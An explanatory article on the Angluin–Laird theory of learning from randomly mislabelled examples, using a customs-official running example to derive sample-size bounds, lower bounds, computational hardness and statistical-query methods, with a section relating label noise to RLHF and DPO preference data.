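# Learning from Noisy Labels: The Angluin–Laird Theory and Training on Imperfect Human Judgements

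## Learning from examples when some labels are wrong

Learning from noisy labels means learning a rule from examples labelled yes or no when some of the labels are wrong. The problem belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computing a learner needs. In the classic treatment, *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988), Angluin and Laird proved that if the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the examples on average, the learner can make up for them with more data. This matters for AI because developers now train AI systems on human judgements, which are sometimes wrong.

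Angluin and Laird's running example is a customs official who wants to recognise smugglers on sight. During a training period, the official searches every traveller thoroughly and records who was smuggling and what each person looked like, including sex, hairstyle and nervousness. After enough searches, the official settles on a yes-or-no rule. But the official sometimes overlooks a smuggler's stash, or detains an ordinary traveller because someone else hid contraband in the luggage. Can the official still arrive at a good rule, and how many more travellers must be searched to do so?

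### What counts as learning

An *example* is one traveller, described by the attributes the official records. Its *label* is the verdict of the search, + for a smuggler and − for anyone else. The *target rule* is the correct labelling, which the official is trying to recover. The official chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules, the *hypothesis class*. The *error* of a candidate is the probability that it disagrees with the target rule about a new traveller drawn from D, the same distribution that supplied the training examples.

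No learner who sees only a sample can promise an error of zero. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proposed a weaker demand, which became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. In its usual form the learner receives two small numbers, ε and δ, and must satisfy one condition:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner outputs a rule whose error is at most ε.

This has to hold for every distribution D and every target rule in the class. The tolerance ε allows for errors on the kinds of travellers the official seldom met. The confidence parameter δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, such as one from a training period when the local price of smuggled goods had collapsed and the usual smugglers stayed at home. The *sample complexity* is the number of labelled examples a learner needs for a given ε and δ.

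Angluin and Laird imagine an official who is content to identify smugglers 80% of the time and wants to be 98% sure that one training period will be enough. They therefore set ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02. The illustration is a little loose, because error is measured over all travellers. If one traveller in a hundred is a smuggler, a rule that lets everyone through has an error of only 0.01, so it meets the criterion without catching any smugglers. When one label is rare, ε has to be well below the share of examples with that label.

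### When every label is right

Suppose that all the labels are correct and that the hypothesis class holds N rules. The learner can then draw

m = (1/ε) ln(N/δ)

labelled examples and output any rule that agrees with all of them. Such a rule always exists, because the target rule is itself in the class.

Angluin and Laird credit this result to Anselm Blumer and three colleagues, and its proof is short. Call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For the m above, e^(−εm) equals δ/N. The class contains at most N − 1 bad rules, so the chance that any of them agrees with all m examples is less than δ.

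Suppose the official records ten yes-or-no attributes and considers only *conjunctions*, rules that require some attributes, forbid others and ignore the rest. Each attribute then has three possible roles, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 rules. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02, the formula gives a sample of 75 travellers. With twenty attributes, the class grows to about 3.5 billion rules and the sample to 130. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the class size and of 1/δ, but halving ε doubles it.

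Some limit on the class is still necessary. MacTutor's *Leslie Valiant receives the 2010 A M Turing Award*, a version of the official commentary on the prize, gives an extreme example from email filtering, in which the rule is that the only spam is the spam already in the training set. This rule fits every past message perfectly but is useless for new messages.

### What one wrong label does

A wrong label is one that disagrees with the target rule, so a learner that keeps only rules that agree with every label will discard the target rule after a single wrong label. It may be left with a worse rule or with no rule at all.

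The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* works through a standard algorithm for learning conjunctions. The algorithm starts with a rule that requires each attribute to be both present and absent, then drops any requirement that a positive example violates. If the search mistakenly labels an innocent traveller + and that traveller shows none of the recorded attributes, the algorithm drops every requirement that an attribute be present and never restores them. The chapter also considers a learner that looks for a rectangle in the plane containing all the positive points and none of the negative ones. With a few wrong labels, no such rectangle may exist.

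More data makes matters worse for this kind of learner. If 5% of searches go wrong, the chance that every search in the sample comes out right is about 2% for 75 searches and about 0.1% for 130. Even at an error rate of 1%, a sample of 75 is more likely than not to contain a wrong label.

### The Classification Noise Process

To do better, a learner needs some assumption about how the errors arise. Angluin and Laird call theirs the *Classification Noise Process*, now commonly known as *random classification noise*. The process draws an example x from D without error. Then, independently for each example, it shows the learner the correct label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label with probability η. The *noise rate* η is the same on every draw and lies below 1/2, but the learner does not know its value. The learner must still come within ε of the target rule, and its predictions are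 judged against the correct labels, not the noisy ones.

This short definition contains four assumptions. They are worth numbering, because real labels can break each of them separately.

1. **A target rule exists and lies in the hypothesis class.** Every example has one correct label, and some rule open to the learner gives that label everywhere.
2. **Errors are independent.** Each label gets its own coin flip, so a mistake about one traveller makes a mistake about the next no likelier, even if the two look exactly alike.
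3. **One noise rate holds for all examples.** A clever smuggler is as easy to catch as a clumsy one, and the official clears the guilty exactly as often as the official accuses the innocent.
4. **The noise leaves the distribution of examples untouched.** Only labels go wrong. The descriptions of the travellers stay accurate, and they come from the same D that defines the error.

Repeated examples are useful when the errors in their labels are independent. If travellers of one description pass through a hundred times and η is 0.05, about five of the labels will be wrong and the majority will be right. But if all the smugglers of that description carry the same kind of false-bottomed suitcase, and every search misses the false bottom, a hundred searches are no better than one. The official will become very confident that such people are innocent. An error that recurs predictably on a recognisable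 kind of example, as this one does, is called a *systematic error*.

Angluin and Laird thought their model suited a setting where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, unreliable one classifies them. It does not fit a noisy transmission line, where random errors in every bit would change the example as well as its label. The learner would then see some other distribution D′ and would measure the error of its rule against D′ instead of D. Their efficient algorithm for a class of logical formulas depends essentially on an undisturbed D. They left for later work non-random noise and the case where no rule in the class matches the target exactly.

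The labels become less informative as η approaches 1/2, which is why η must stay below that value. A smuggler is labelled + with probability 1 − η and an innocent traveller with probability η. Only the difference between these probabilities, 1 − 2η, makes the labels useful for telling the two apart. It is 0.9 when η = 0.05 and 0.1 when η = 0.45. When η = 1/2, the difference is zero and every traveller's label is a fair coin flip, so no amount of data or computing can recover the target rule from the labels.

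When the noise rate is above 1/2, the labels become informative again, but they agree more often with the opposite of the target rule. A target rule with noise rate η produces exactly the same data as its complement (the rule that reverses every answer) with noise rate 1 − η. A learner could tell them apart only if the complement lay outside the hypothesis class, a possibility that Angluin and Laird mention and set aside. When the noise rate is just below 1/2, learning is still possible but takes more examples and computation. Angluin and Laird allow an efficient learner a running time polynomial in 1/(1 − 2η_b), where η_b is an upper bound on the noise rate that is less than 1/2, and they show that the number of examples needed is also at most polynomial in this quantity.

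### Human judgements as training labels

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are now trained in much the same way, with human annotators in place of the customs search. The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and *Japanese Handwriting Generation Based on Human Preference Feedback Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Kuwata, 2026) traces it to work by Christiano and colleagues. Annotators read a query and two answers generated by a model, and choose the better answer. Each judgement is a *preference comparison*, in which the query and its two answers are the example and the annotator's choice is the label. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good comparisons are expensive to collect in quantity, so it costs money to make up for wrong labels with more data. Developers then fit a *reward model*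 to the comparisons, which gives any answer a numerical score. They usually make the Bradley–Terry assumption that a larger difference in score makes the preference more predictable. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score highly. A penalty keeps the language model near its starting point because, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains, the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from.

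Rafailov and colleagues' method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much likelier the model in training is to produce it than the starting model was. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it changes the model most on pairs that the model currently ranks against the label. This is sensible when the label is right, but when the label is wrong and the model had the order right, these large changes go in the wrong direction. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as noisier than the data for instruction tuning, the stage in which a model learns the format of following instructions. How much harm the noise does depends on its kind. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that 50% of a population believes,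 which a model ought to know about without asserting it in half of its answers. If the annotators are a representative sample of that population and each chooses by belief, their noise rate on that question is 1/2, however careful they are on everything else.

### Where the theory came from

In Valiant's 1984 model, the learner has two sources of data, a routine that supplies random positive examples and an "oracle" that answers whether a given case is positive, and neither makes mistakes. Valiant remarked that in a real system the oracle might be a human expert, which makes this assumption look optimistic. The learner had to succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/h and miss at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases, and its rule could never label a negative case positive. Later authors replaced h with two separate parameters, which Valiant conceded would be more precise. The Turing Award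 commentary on the MacTutor site suggests that this paper may be Valiant's greatest single contribution, because machine learning in the early 1980s was a busy field without agreed mathematical foundations, so researchers could not tell whether their own methods had failed or the task was impossible.

A year later, Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, adapted the 1984 algorithm to handle a small share of wrong examples, which, as Angluin and Laird recount, an adversary could choose to do the most damage. Learning under those conditions is possible only when the error rate is very low. In his 1982 statistical work, Vladimir Vapnik allowed random labels but looked for the rule that best fits the data, errors included, which may not be the true rule. In 1986, J. R. Quinlan corrupted attributes and labels separately in experiments and found that wrong labels generally did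 more damage.

Laird studied random errors in a 1987 Yale doctoral dissertation, *Learning from good data and bad*. Laird's article with Angluin draws on the dissertation. The journal *Machine Learning* received the manuscript in June 1987, when Laird was already at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Kluwer published Laird's book *Learning from Good and Bad Data* in March 1988. Random errors can defeat a search for a rule that agrees with every example, so the article instead picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest. George Shackelford and Dennis Volper independently discovered the same theorem.

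## How many noisy examples are enough

Random label errors shrink the differences in how often rules agree with the labels, but they don't change the ranking. If one rule agrees with the target more often than another does, it will also, on average, agree more often with the noisy labels. Angluin and Laird use this fact to calculate a sample size. They work out how much more often, on average, the target agrees with the noisy labels than any bad rule does, and then how many examples are needed to make it unlikely that chance will hide that difference.

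### The target rule still fits best

Take a rule with error d, so that it gives the wrong verdict on a fraction d of travellers. A noisy label can contradict this rule in two ways. Either the rule is wrong about the traveller and the label is right, which happens with probability d(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − d)η. The sum is the rule's expected *disagreement rate*:

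p = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The target rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the labels only where the official made a mistake, which happens at rate η. Any rule with positive error disagrees more often, because 1 − 2η is positive. A bad rule, meaning one with error above ε, has a disagreement rate more than ε(1 − 2η) above the target's. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the target disagrees with 20% of the labels and every bad rule disagrees with more than 26%.

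The same identity shows that a noisy test set can still rank rules correctly. Suppose two rules have true errors of 5% and 10%, and an examiner compares them on fresh travellers whose labels are wrong 20% of the time. The rules will appear to err on about 23% and 26% of travellers. The gap shrinks from five points to three, but the order stays the same. An examiner who knows η can also recover each rule's true error d from its apparent error p, since d = (p − η)/(1 − 2η).

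All this depends on the noise rate being the same for every traveller. When some kinds of traveller are harder to judge than others, a wrong rule can have the lowest expected disagreement rate, even if the average noise rate is below one half.

### From the lead to a sample size

The official sees only the rates in a sample, not the expected rates. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 bounds the probability that the two differ by a given amount or more. In m independent trials that each succeed with probability p, the observed success rate is p + t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). The same bound holds for a rate of p − t or less.

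Suppose the official knows an upper bound η_b on the noise rate, with η_b below 1/2. The target's lead over any bad rule is then at least s = ε(1 − 2η_b). Draw a line halfway across this gap, at a disagreement rate of η + s/2. For a bad rule to match or beat the target, either the target's observed rate must rise to the line or the bad rule's must fall to it. Each of these is a deviation of at least s/2, so each has probability at most e^(−ms²/2). Angluin and Laird choose the sample size

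m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²),

which makes that probability equal to δ/(2N). The target and the bad rules together number at most N, so the chance that any of them crosses the line is at most δ/2. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with a little to spare, the rule with the fewest disagreements has an error of at most ε.

The bound η_b affects only how many travellers the official searches. The official then picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, without using the noise rate.

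Hoeffding's inequality requires the errors to be independent. If the official searches travellers in batches of ten, and a tired assistant gets each batch either all right or all wrong, then each batch contains only one independent coin flip of noise. The same proof still works if we count batches instead of travellers, but it then requires ten times as many travellers.

### A worked example

Suppose the official records twenty yes-or-no attributes and considers all rules that either require or ignore each one. The class then has N = 2^20 rules, a little over a million. Let ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula for the noise-free case gives about 169 travellers. With noise, Angluin and Laird's formula gives about 9,751 at η_b = 0.2 and about 87,759 at η_b = 0.4.

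Only part of this jump comes from the noise. Setting η_b = 0 in the noisy formula gives about 3,510 travellers, although 169 are enough when every label is right. This factor of about 21 comes from the method of proof, which replaces 1/ε with 2/ε². The noise contributes the remaining factor of 1/(1 − 2η_b)², which is 2.8 at η_b = 0.2 and 25 at η_b = 0.4.

The proof is loose because it treats every rule's disagreement rate as an unknown to be measured. With perfect labels, the target rule never disagrees with a label, so a single disagreement eliminates a rule. With noisy labels, the learner has to compare two disagreement rates that both fluctuate. The fluctuations shrink only in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of examples. Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes four times the data.

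At η_b = 0.2, a given rule has at most about a one in 42 million chance of crossing the halfway line, by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance has to be this small because the official is comparing over a million rules, and a single bad rule that crosses the line can lead to the wrong choice. As with perfect labels, the number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of the class. With forty attributes, the sample at η_b = 0.2 rises from 9,751 to about 17,453. However, Aslam (1995), in *Noise Tolerant Algorithms for Learning and Searching*, points out that Angluin and Laird's general method of searching through the rules is too slow to be practical in most cases.

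The learned rule can be far more accurate than its training labels. At η_b = 0.4, up to two labels in five may be wrong, yet the official learns a rule that errs on at most one traveller in ten. The error rate can be pushed lower still, because the formula gives a finite sample size for any ε above zero. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) describes this as the main contrast with errors chosen by an adversary, where the noise rate essentially limits any learner's accuracy.

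### Finding a bound on the noise rate

In practice, nobody tells the official that at most 20% of the searches go wrong. Angluin and Laird show that the official can find a suitable η_b from the same kind of noisy data, knowing only that the true rate is below one half. Their method again uses the disagreement identity. The target has the lowest expected disagreement rate in the class, and that rate equals η, so the lowest *observed* rate is an estimate of the noise rate.

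The difficulty is that η_b must fit between η and 1/2, and the official does not know how narrow that space is. The procedure therefore tries the guesses 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 1/2. For each guess, the official draws a new sample, tests every rule on it and notes the lowest disagreement rate. If this rate is below the guess by more than a safety margin, the official stops and takes the guess as η_b. The margin starts at 1/8 and halves in each round, so the samples must grow. For the class of 2^20 rules and δ = 0.05, the first four rounds are:

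| Round | Guess for η_b | Stop if the lowest rate is below | Travellers in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 607 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 2,513 |
| 3 | 0.4375 | 0.40625 | 10,407 |
| 4 | 0.46875 | 0.453125 | 43,044 |

The samples are large enough that, with high probability, no rule's observed rate differs from its expected rate by more than the margin in any round. In that case, the lowest observed rate is at least η minus the margin, so if it is below the guess minus the margin, η must be below the guess.

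Suppose the true noise rate is 0.2. In round 1, the lowest observed rate might be 0.19, which is not below 0.125, so the official moves on to round 2. A bound of 0.25 would have been valid, but the evidence from 607 travellers is too weak to confirm it. In round 2, the lowest rate might be 0.20, which is below 0.3125, so the official stops with η_b = 0.375. The search has used 3,120 travellers.

The overcautious bound adds more travellers to the total than the search does. At η_b = 0.375, the main formula gives a sample of about 56,166 travellers, compared with 9,751 if the official had known the true rate. The data already collected support a tighter bound. The lowest rate in round 2 was 0.20 and the margin was 1/16, so the noise rate is at most 0.2625, by the same reasoning that justified stopping. Setting η_b to 0.2625 cuts the main sample to about 15,558.

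Even without this refinement, the procedure stops with high probability by round 1 + ⌈log₂(1/(1 − 2η))⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. At that point 1 − 2η_b is still more than a quarter of 1 − 2η, so the main sample is less than sixteen times what the official would need if η were known exactly. The number of travellers needed for the search grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2η)² and does not depend on ε. The search and the main learning stage can each fail with probability δ, so an official who wants 95% confidence overall should run each with δ = 0.025.

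The estimate depends on the assumption that the target rule is in the class. If the best available rule errs on 10% of travellers and 20% of the labels are wrong, the lowest expected disagreement rate is 0.26. The official would see about the same rate if the class contained a perfect rule and 26% of the labels were wrong, so he cannot tell from this rate alone whether the errors come from the rules or the labels. Angluin and Laird remark that having no exact match in the class is somewhat like having noisy data for a correct rule.

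### A sharper bound

Laird's dissertation already contained a better upper bound on the sample size, which depends on 1/ε rather than 1/ε². A short calculation explains the improvement.

When a bad rule and the target give a traveller the same verdict, the label counts against both or neither, so it has no effect on which rule has fewer disagreements. Only the *contested* travellers matter, those on whom the two rules give opposite verdicts. Each contested label agrees with the target with probability 1 − η. The bad rule can do at least as well as the target only if at least half of the contested labels are wrong.

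If there are k contested travellers, a standard bound on coin flips puts the probability of this at no more than (2√(η(1 − η)))^k. The number k is itself random, because each traveller is contested with probability d. Averaging over k gives

(1 − d(1 − 2√(η(1 − η))))^m,

which is at most e^(−εm(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))) for every bad rule. Adding up over the rules, as before, shows that a sufficient sample size is

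m = ln(N/δ) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

When η = 0, this is exactly the noise-free formula. An official who does not know η can put η_b in its place. For the class of 2^20 rules, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 as before, the two bounds compare as follows:

| η_b | Using Hoeffding on every rule's rate | Counting only contested travellers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,510 | 169 |
| 0.1 | 5,485 | 421 |
| 0.2 | 9,751 | 843 |
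| 0.4 | 87,759 | 8,344 |
| 0.45 | 351,036 | 33,633 |

These figures correct the earlier estimate of how much of the sample size is due to noise and how much to a loose proof. Under the tighter bound, 20% noise requires five times as many examples as perfect labels, and 40% noise requires about 49 times as many. The looser formula gives smaller multiples because it greatly overestimates the sample needed when there is no noise. At both noise levels, it still gives more than ten times too many travellers.

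In a sample of 843 travellers, a rule with error 0.1 disagrees with the correct rule on about 84. At 20% noise, about 17 of those 84 labels will be wrong, but at least 42 would have to be wrong for the bad rule to fit the labels as well as the correct one. Halving ε halves the share of travellers on whom the rules disagree, so the official must search twice as many people to find the same number of them, and the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε.

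The uniform noise rate matters here too, because it guarantees that wherever a competing rule disagrees with the target, the label is more likely to match the target, always by the same margin. With arbitrary noise, a competing rule might differ from the best rule on most travellers, and the labels for those travellers might be close to fair coin flips. The competing rule's total disadvantage could still be ε, but each label would give almost no evidence of it. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) prove lower bounds for this more general setting, where the sample has to grow as 1/ε² when even the best rule makes some errors.

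### Classes with infinitely many rules

The factor ln N is useless when the class is infinite, as it is for rectangles in the plane. A learner can still learn some infinite classes, because on any finite sample many of their rules give the same labels. The standard measure of a class's complexity is the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points + or −, some rule in the class gives those labels. The VC dimension d_VC is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

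The VC dimension of rectangles with horizontal and vertical sides is 4. Four points arranged in a diamond can be shattered, since a rectangle can contain any subset of them and exclude the rest. No set of five points can be shattered, because a rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the set must also contain at least one remaining point.

Shattering d points takes at least 2^d different rules, so the VC dimension of a finite class of N rules is at most log₂ N. The official's class of 2^20 rules reaches this limit. Suppose each of twenty travellers lacks only one of the twenty attributes, a different one for each traveller. A rule accuses the travellers who have every attribute it requires. By choosing which attributes to require, the official can produce any pattern of verdicts on the twenty travellers, so d_VC = 20.

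For perfect labels, Blumer and colleagues showed that a class is learnable from a finite sample exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Angluin and Laird report that Laird extended this result to random classification noise. Given unlimited computing, the noise therefore affects how much data a learner needs, but not which classes it can learn. In *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Fischer and colleagues (1997) showed that if η = 1/2 − Δ, the rule with the fewest disagreements is good enough after about d_VC/(εΔ²) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since Δ is half of 1 − 2η, the number of examples again scales with 1/(1 − 2η)².

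### Why the cost of noise cannot be avoided

No method can avoid the factor 1/(1 − 2η)², even one cleverer than counting disagreements, and a class of two rules is enough to show why. Suppose the rules differ only on travellers who wear a red scarf, who make up slightly more than a fraction ε of all arrivals. One rule classifies these travellers as smugglers and the other as innocent. Choosing the wrong rule gives an error above ε, so the official must choose the right one, and only the labels of travellers in red scarves can help.

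If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, then after k labels the correct answer leads by k(1 − 2η) on average, with random variation of up to about √k. The lead stands out from chance only when k is larger than about 1/(1 − 2η)². At 40% noise, 25 labels give an average lead of 5, and the variation is almost as large. With 100 labels, the lead is 20 and the variation about 10. At 45% noise, the official needs 100 labels just to get a lead about as large as the variation. To collect k such labels, the official has to search about k/ε travellers.

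Gentile and Helmbold (1998), in *Improved Lower Bounds for Learning from Noisy Examples*, credit Javed Aslam and Scott Decatur with a lower bound based on a two-rule problem of this kind. The bound, which also accounts for the confidence the official wants, is on the order of ln(1/δ)/(ε(1 − 2η)²) examples. Larger classes need more examples. Simon (1993), in *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts*, treats a broader problem in which each example has its own probability of a + label, and the learner must estimate these probabilities to within γ on all but a fraction ε of examples. Simon's lower bound grows as 1/(εγ²), multiplied by a quantity related to the VC dimension. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use Simon's work to show that their sample size, about d_VC/(εΔ²), cannot be reduced significantly.

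Gentile and Helmbold explain such limits in terms of information. They calculate how many bits a learner needs about the target and the most bits a noisy example can supply. Dividing the first by the second gives a minimum sample size. This minimum holds for every method, however much computing it uses, even if the learner knows the noise rate and the distribution of examples in advance.

For a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand, a correct label is worth one bit. A label that is wrong with probability η is worth

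1 + η log₂ η + (1 − η) log₂(1 − η)

bits. This comes to about 0.28 bits at 20% noise, 0.029 at 40% and 0.007 at 45%. Near η = 1/2, the value is close to 0.72(1 − 2η)², which is the inverse of the factor in the sample bounds. An official whose searches go wrong 40% of the time therefore learns about as much from 34 labels as from one perfect label.

For some classes, noise also changes how the required sample size grows as ε shrinks. Gentile and Helmbold consider rules that accept a union of k intervals on a line. They divide the line into k stretches and each stretch into 1/(4ε) slots, and let the target accept one slot in each stretch. If ε = 0.01, a stretch has 25 slots. With perfect labels, the learner can identify the right slot in a stretch from a single + label. With noise, false + labels appear in every slot, so the learner needs more examples to tell which slot is right. At a constant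 noise rate, the required sample size grows as (1/ε) log(1/ε), rather than 1/ε as with perfect labels. A version of Laird's analysis gives a matching upper bound for a learner who knows the distribution, so for these classes the extra logarithm is one of the effects of noise.

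## Which rules can be learned from noisy labels in reasonable time

A sample can hold enough information to identify a good rule even when there is no known way to find that rule in reasonable time. Suppose the official records 100 yes-or-no attributes, and each candidate rule requires or ignores each one. At 20% noise, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Laird's sharper bound requires only 3,616 travellers. But there are 2^100 rules, about 10^30, and a computer testing a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years to test them all.

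With perfect labels, this search is unnecessary because the standard algorithm for conjunctions needs only one pass through the data. But a single wrong label can make that algorithm fail. Choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels copes with wrong labels, but it is unclear whether that rule can be found quickly.

### Why the best-fitting rule is hard to find

Even for rules this simple, there is probably no polynomial-time method for finding the one that disagrees with the fewest labels. Angluin and Laird prove that it is *NP-complete* to decide, given a list of labelled examples and a number c, whether any rule of this kind disagrees with at most c of the labels. A proposed rule is easy to check, but a polynomial-time method for finding one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem whose answers are easy to check, and nobody has found one.

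Their proof starts from a problem about graphs, which consist of points (vertices), some joined by lines (edges). A *vertex cover* is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Deciding whether a graph has a cover of at most c vertices is a standard NP-complete problem. Angluin and Laird turn any graph into a sample in which the minimum number of disagreements equals the size of the smallest cover.

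Each vertex becomes an attribute, and requiring the attribute stands for putting the vertex in the cover. Take three vertices in a row, with edges 1–2 and 2–3. The sample is:

| Comes from | Attributes 1, 2, 3 | Label | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | 0, 1, 1 | + | 1 |
| Vertex 2 | 1, 0, 1 | + | 1 |
| Vertex 3 | 1, 1, 0 | + | 1 |
| Edge 1–2 | 0, 0, 1 | − | 4 |
| Edge 2–3 | 1, 0, 0 | − | 4 |

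Each attribute a rule requires adds one disagreement, because the rule rejects the + example that lacks it. Each uncovered edge adds four, because the rule accepts all four copies of that edge's − example. A rule that requires only attribute 2 covers both edges and has one disagreement. Requiring only attribute 1 or only attribute 3 gives five, any two attributes give two, all three give three, and a rule with no requirements gives eight. The rule with the fewest disagreements therefore gives the smallest cover, vertex 2. Adding an edge between vertices 1 and 3 adds four − examples of the form 0, 1, 0, and raises both the minimum number of disagreements and the size of the smallest cover to two.

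For a graph of n vertices, the construction includes n + 1 copies of each edge example. A rule that misses even one edge therefore disagrees with more examples than a rule that requires every attribute, so the best-fitting rule always covers every edge.

We can no longer safely infer that an NP-complete problem takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an AI-discovered algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying many small conditions on n yes-or-no variables. The exponent of the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. OpenAI had announced a similar result a day earlier. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the results have no practical use so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071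 variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

The more important limitation of the 1988 theorem is that it concerns worst-case samples. Random label flips need not produce samples like the one above, and a learner only needs a rule close to the target, even if another rule fits the sample better.

The learner does not have this option when the labels may be arbitrary, because there may be no target to get close to, only a best fit. *Efficient Proper Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces* (Neeman, 2026) studies this problem for halfspaces, rules that compare a weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold. For uniformly distributed examples, its algorithm comes within ε of the best halfspace in time polynomial in n plus 2^poly(1/ε), provided the learner may choose which examples to have labelled. Even in this favourable setting, the guaranteed running time grows exponentially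 as ε shrinks.

### Testing one clause at a time

Angluin and Laird use this approach for a broader class of rules, the *k-CNF formulas*. A *clause* is a list of at most k conditions joined by "or", such as "nervous or carrying a heavy suitcase". A k-CNF formula joins clauses by "and", so a smuggler must satisfy all of them. With twenty attributes and k = 2, there are at most 41² = 1,681 clauses, but they can be combined in far too many ways to test every formula, so the procedure tests each clause separately.

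To test a clause, the official looks only at the travellers who fail it. If the clause belongs to the target rule, all these travellers are innocent, so any + labels among them are mistakes, and the share of + labels is η on average. If the clause does not belong to the target, some fraction q of these travellers may be smugglers, and the expected share of + labels is then η + q(1 − 2η), by the same calculation as for a rule's disagreement rate.

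Suppose that η = 0.2 and that 1,000 travellers fail each of two clauses. The first clause is in the target, so about 200 of the travellers who fail it will have the label +. Of the 1,000 who fail the second clause, 300 are smugglers, so about 380 will have the label +. The official keeps the first clause and discards the second, which would have let those 300 smugglers through.

Some clauses are too hard to test because almost every traveller satisfies them, but the official can leave these out because they would hardly ever change a verdict. Of the remaining clauses, the official must discard any clause if the smugglers who fail it make up a significant share of all travellers. Angluin and Laird set the two thresholds low enough that the total error would be at most ε even if every clause contributed its maximum error.

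The test also needs an estimate of η. The lowest share of + labels among the testable clauses usually provides one, because it comes from a clause in the target. If no testable clause is in the target, almost every traveller satisfies the target rule and is a smuggler, so nearly all the − labels are mistakes and their share of the sample is close to η. The procedure takes the smaller of the two estimates and keeps each testable clause whose share of + labels is below a cutoff slightly above that estimate.

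For fixed k, the running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − 2η_b). The rules in the NP-completeness proof are 1-CNF formulas, with one required attribute per clause. So a learner can efficiently find a good rule in a class where finding the best-fitting rule is NP-complete. The good rule may not have the fewest disagreements with the sample, but with high probability its true error is below ε.

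All of this depends on the noise rate being the same in every group. If searches gave the wrong result for 38% of travellers who fail a correct clause and 20% of everyone else, that clause would look just like the harmful one above.

### Learning from averages alone

The k-CNF procedure uses the labels only to estimate proportions, which no single traveller affects much. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, built a general model on this idea. The learner makes *statistical queries* and never sees an individual labelled example. Each query specifies a yes-or-no property of a labelled example and a *tolerance* τ. The reply is the probability that a random, correctly labelled example has the property, accurate to within τ.

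For example, the official might ask what share of travellers are nervous smugglers, with a tolerance τ of 0.01. If the true share is 12%, the reply can be anything from 11% to 13%, and the learner must succeed with any replies within the tolerance. An efficient learner may make only polynomially many queries, each about a property that is quick to check. The value of 1/τ may also grow only polynomially, because answering a query with a smaller tolerance could require an infeasibly large sample.

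If the labels are correct, about 1/τ² examples are enough to answer a query. Noisy labels need a correction. Write the correct label y as +1 or −1, let ỹ be the noisy label, and let g(x) be any quantity that depends only on the traveller's description. Because the chance of a flip is the same for every x,

E[ỹ g(x)] = (1 − η)E[y g(x)] − ηE[y g(x)] = (1 − 2η)E[y g(x)].

Noise shrinks the average by a known factor, 1 − 2η, so dividing by that factor recovers the clean average but also magnifies sampling error. To get within τ of the clean average, the official must measure the noisy one to within τ(1 − 2η), which takes a number of examples proportional to 1/(τ²(1 − 2η)²). For one average with τ = 0.05 and 95% confidence, when g(x) lies between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2,952 examples without noise, 8,198 at 20% noise and 73,778 at 40%.

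This correction works for every statistical query. Let χ(x, y) be 1 if the labelled example has the property and 0 if not. Then χ(x, y) = a(x) + y g(x), where a(x) is half the sum of χ(x, +1) and χ(x, −1), and g(x) is half their difference. The average of a(x) does not depend on the labels, so noise does not change it. Suppose 30% of travellers are nervous and 12% are nervous smugglers. At 20% noise, 13.2% will be nervous and labelled +. The average of a(x) is half of 30%, or 15%. The noisy figure is 1.8 points below that. Dividing this gap by 0.6 gives 3 points, so the official subtracts 3 from 15 and recovers the correct 12%.

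This correction requires knowing η, whereas choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements does not. Kearns tries a series of closely spaced guesses for η, runs the learner once for each, and keeps the rule that agrees best with the noisy labels. This works because one of the guesses must be close to the true η, and uniform noise doesn't change how rules rank by accuracy.

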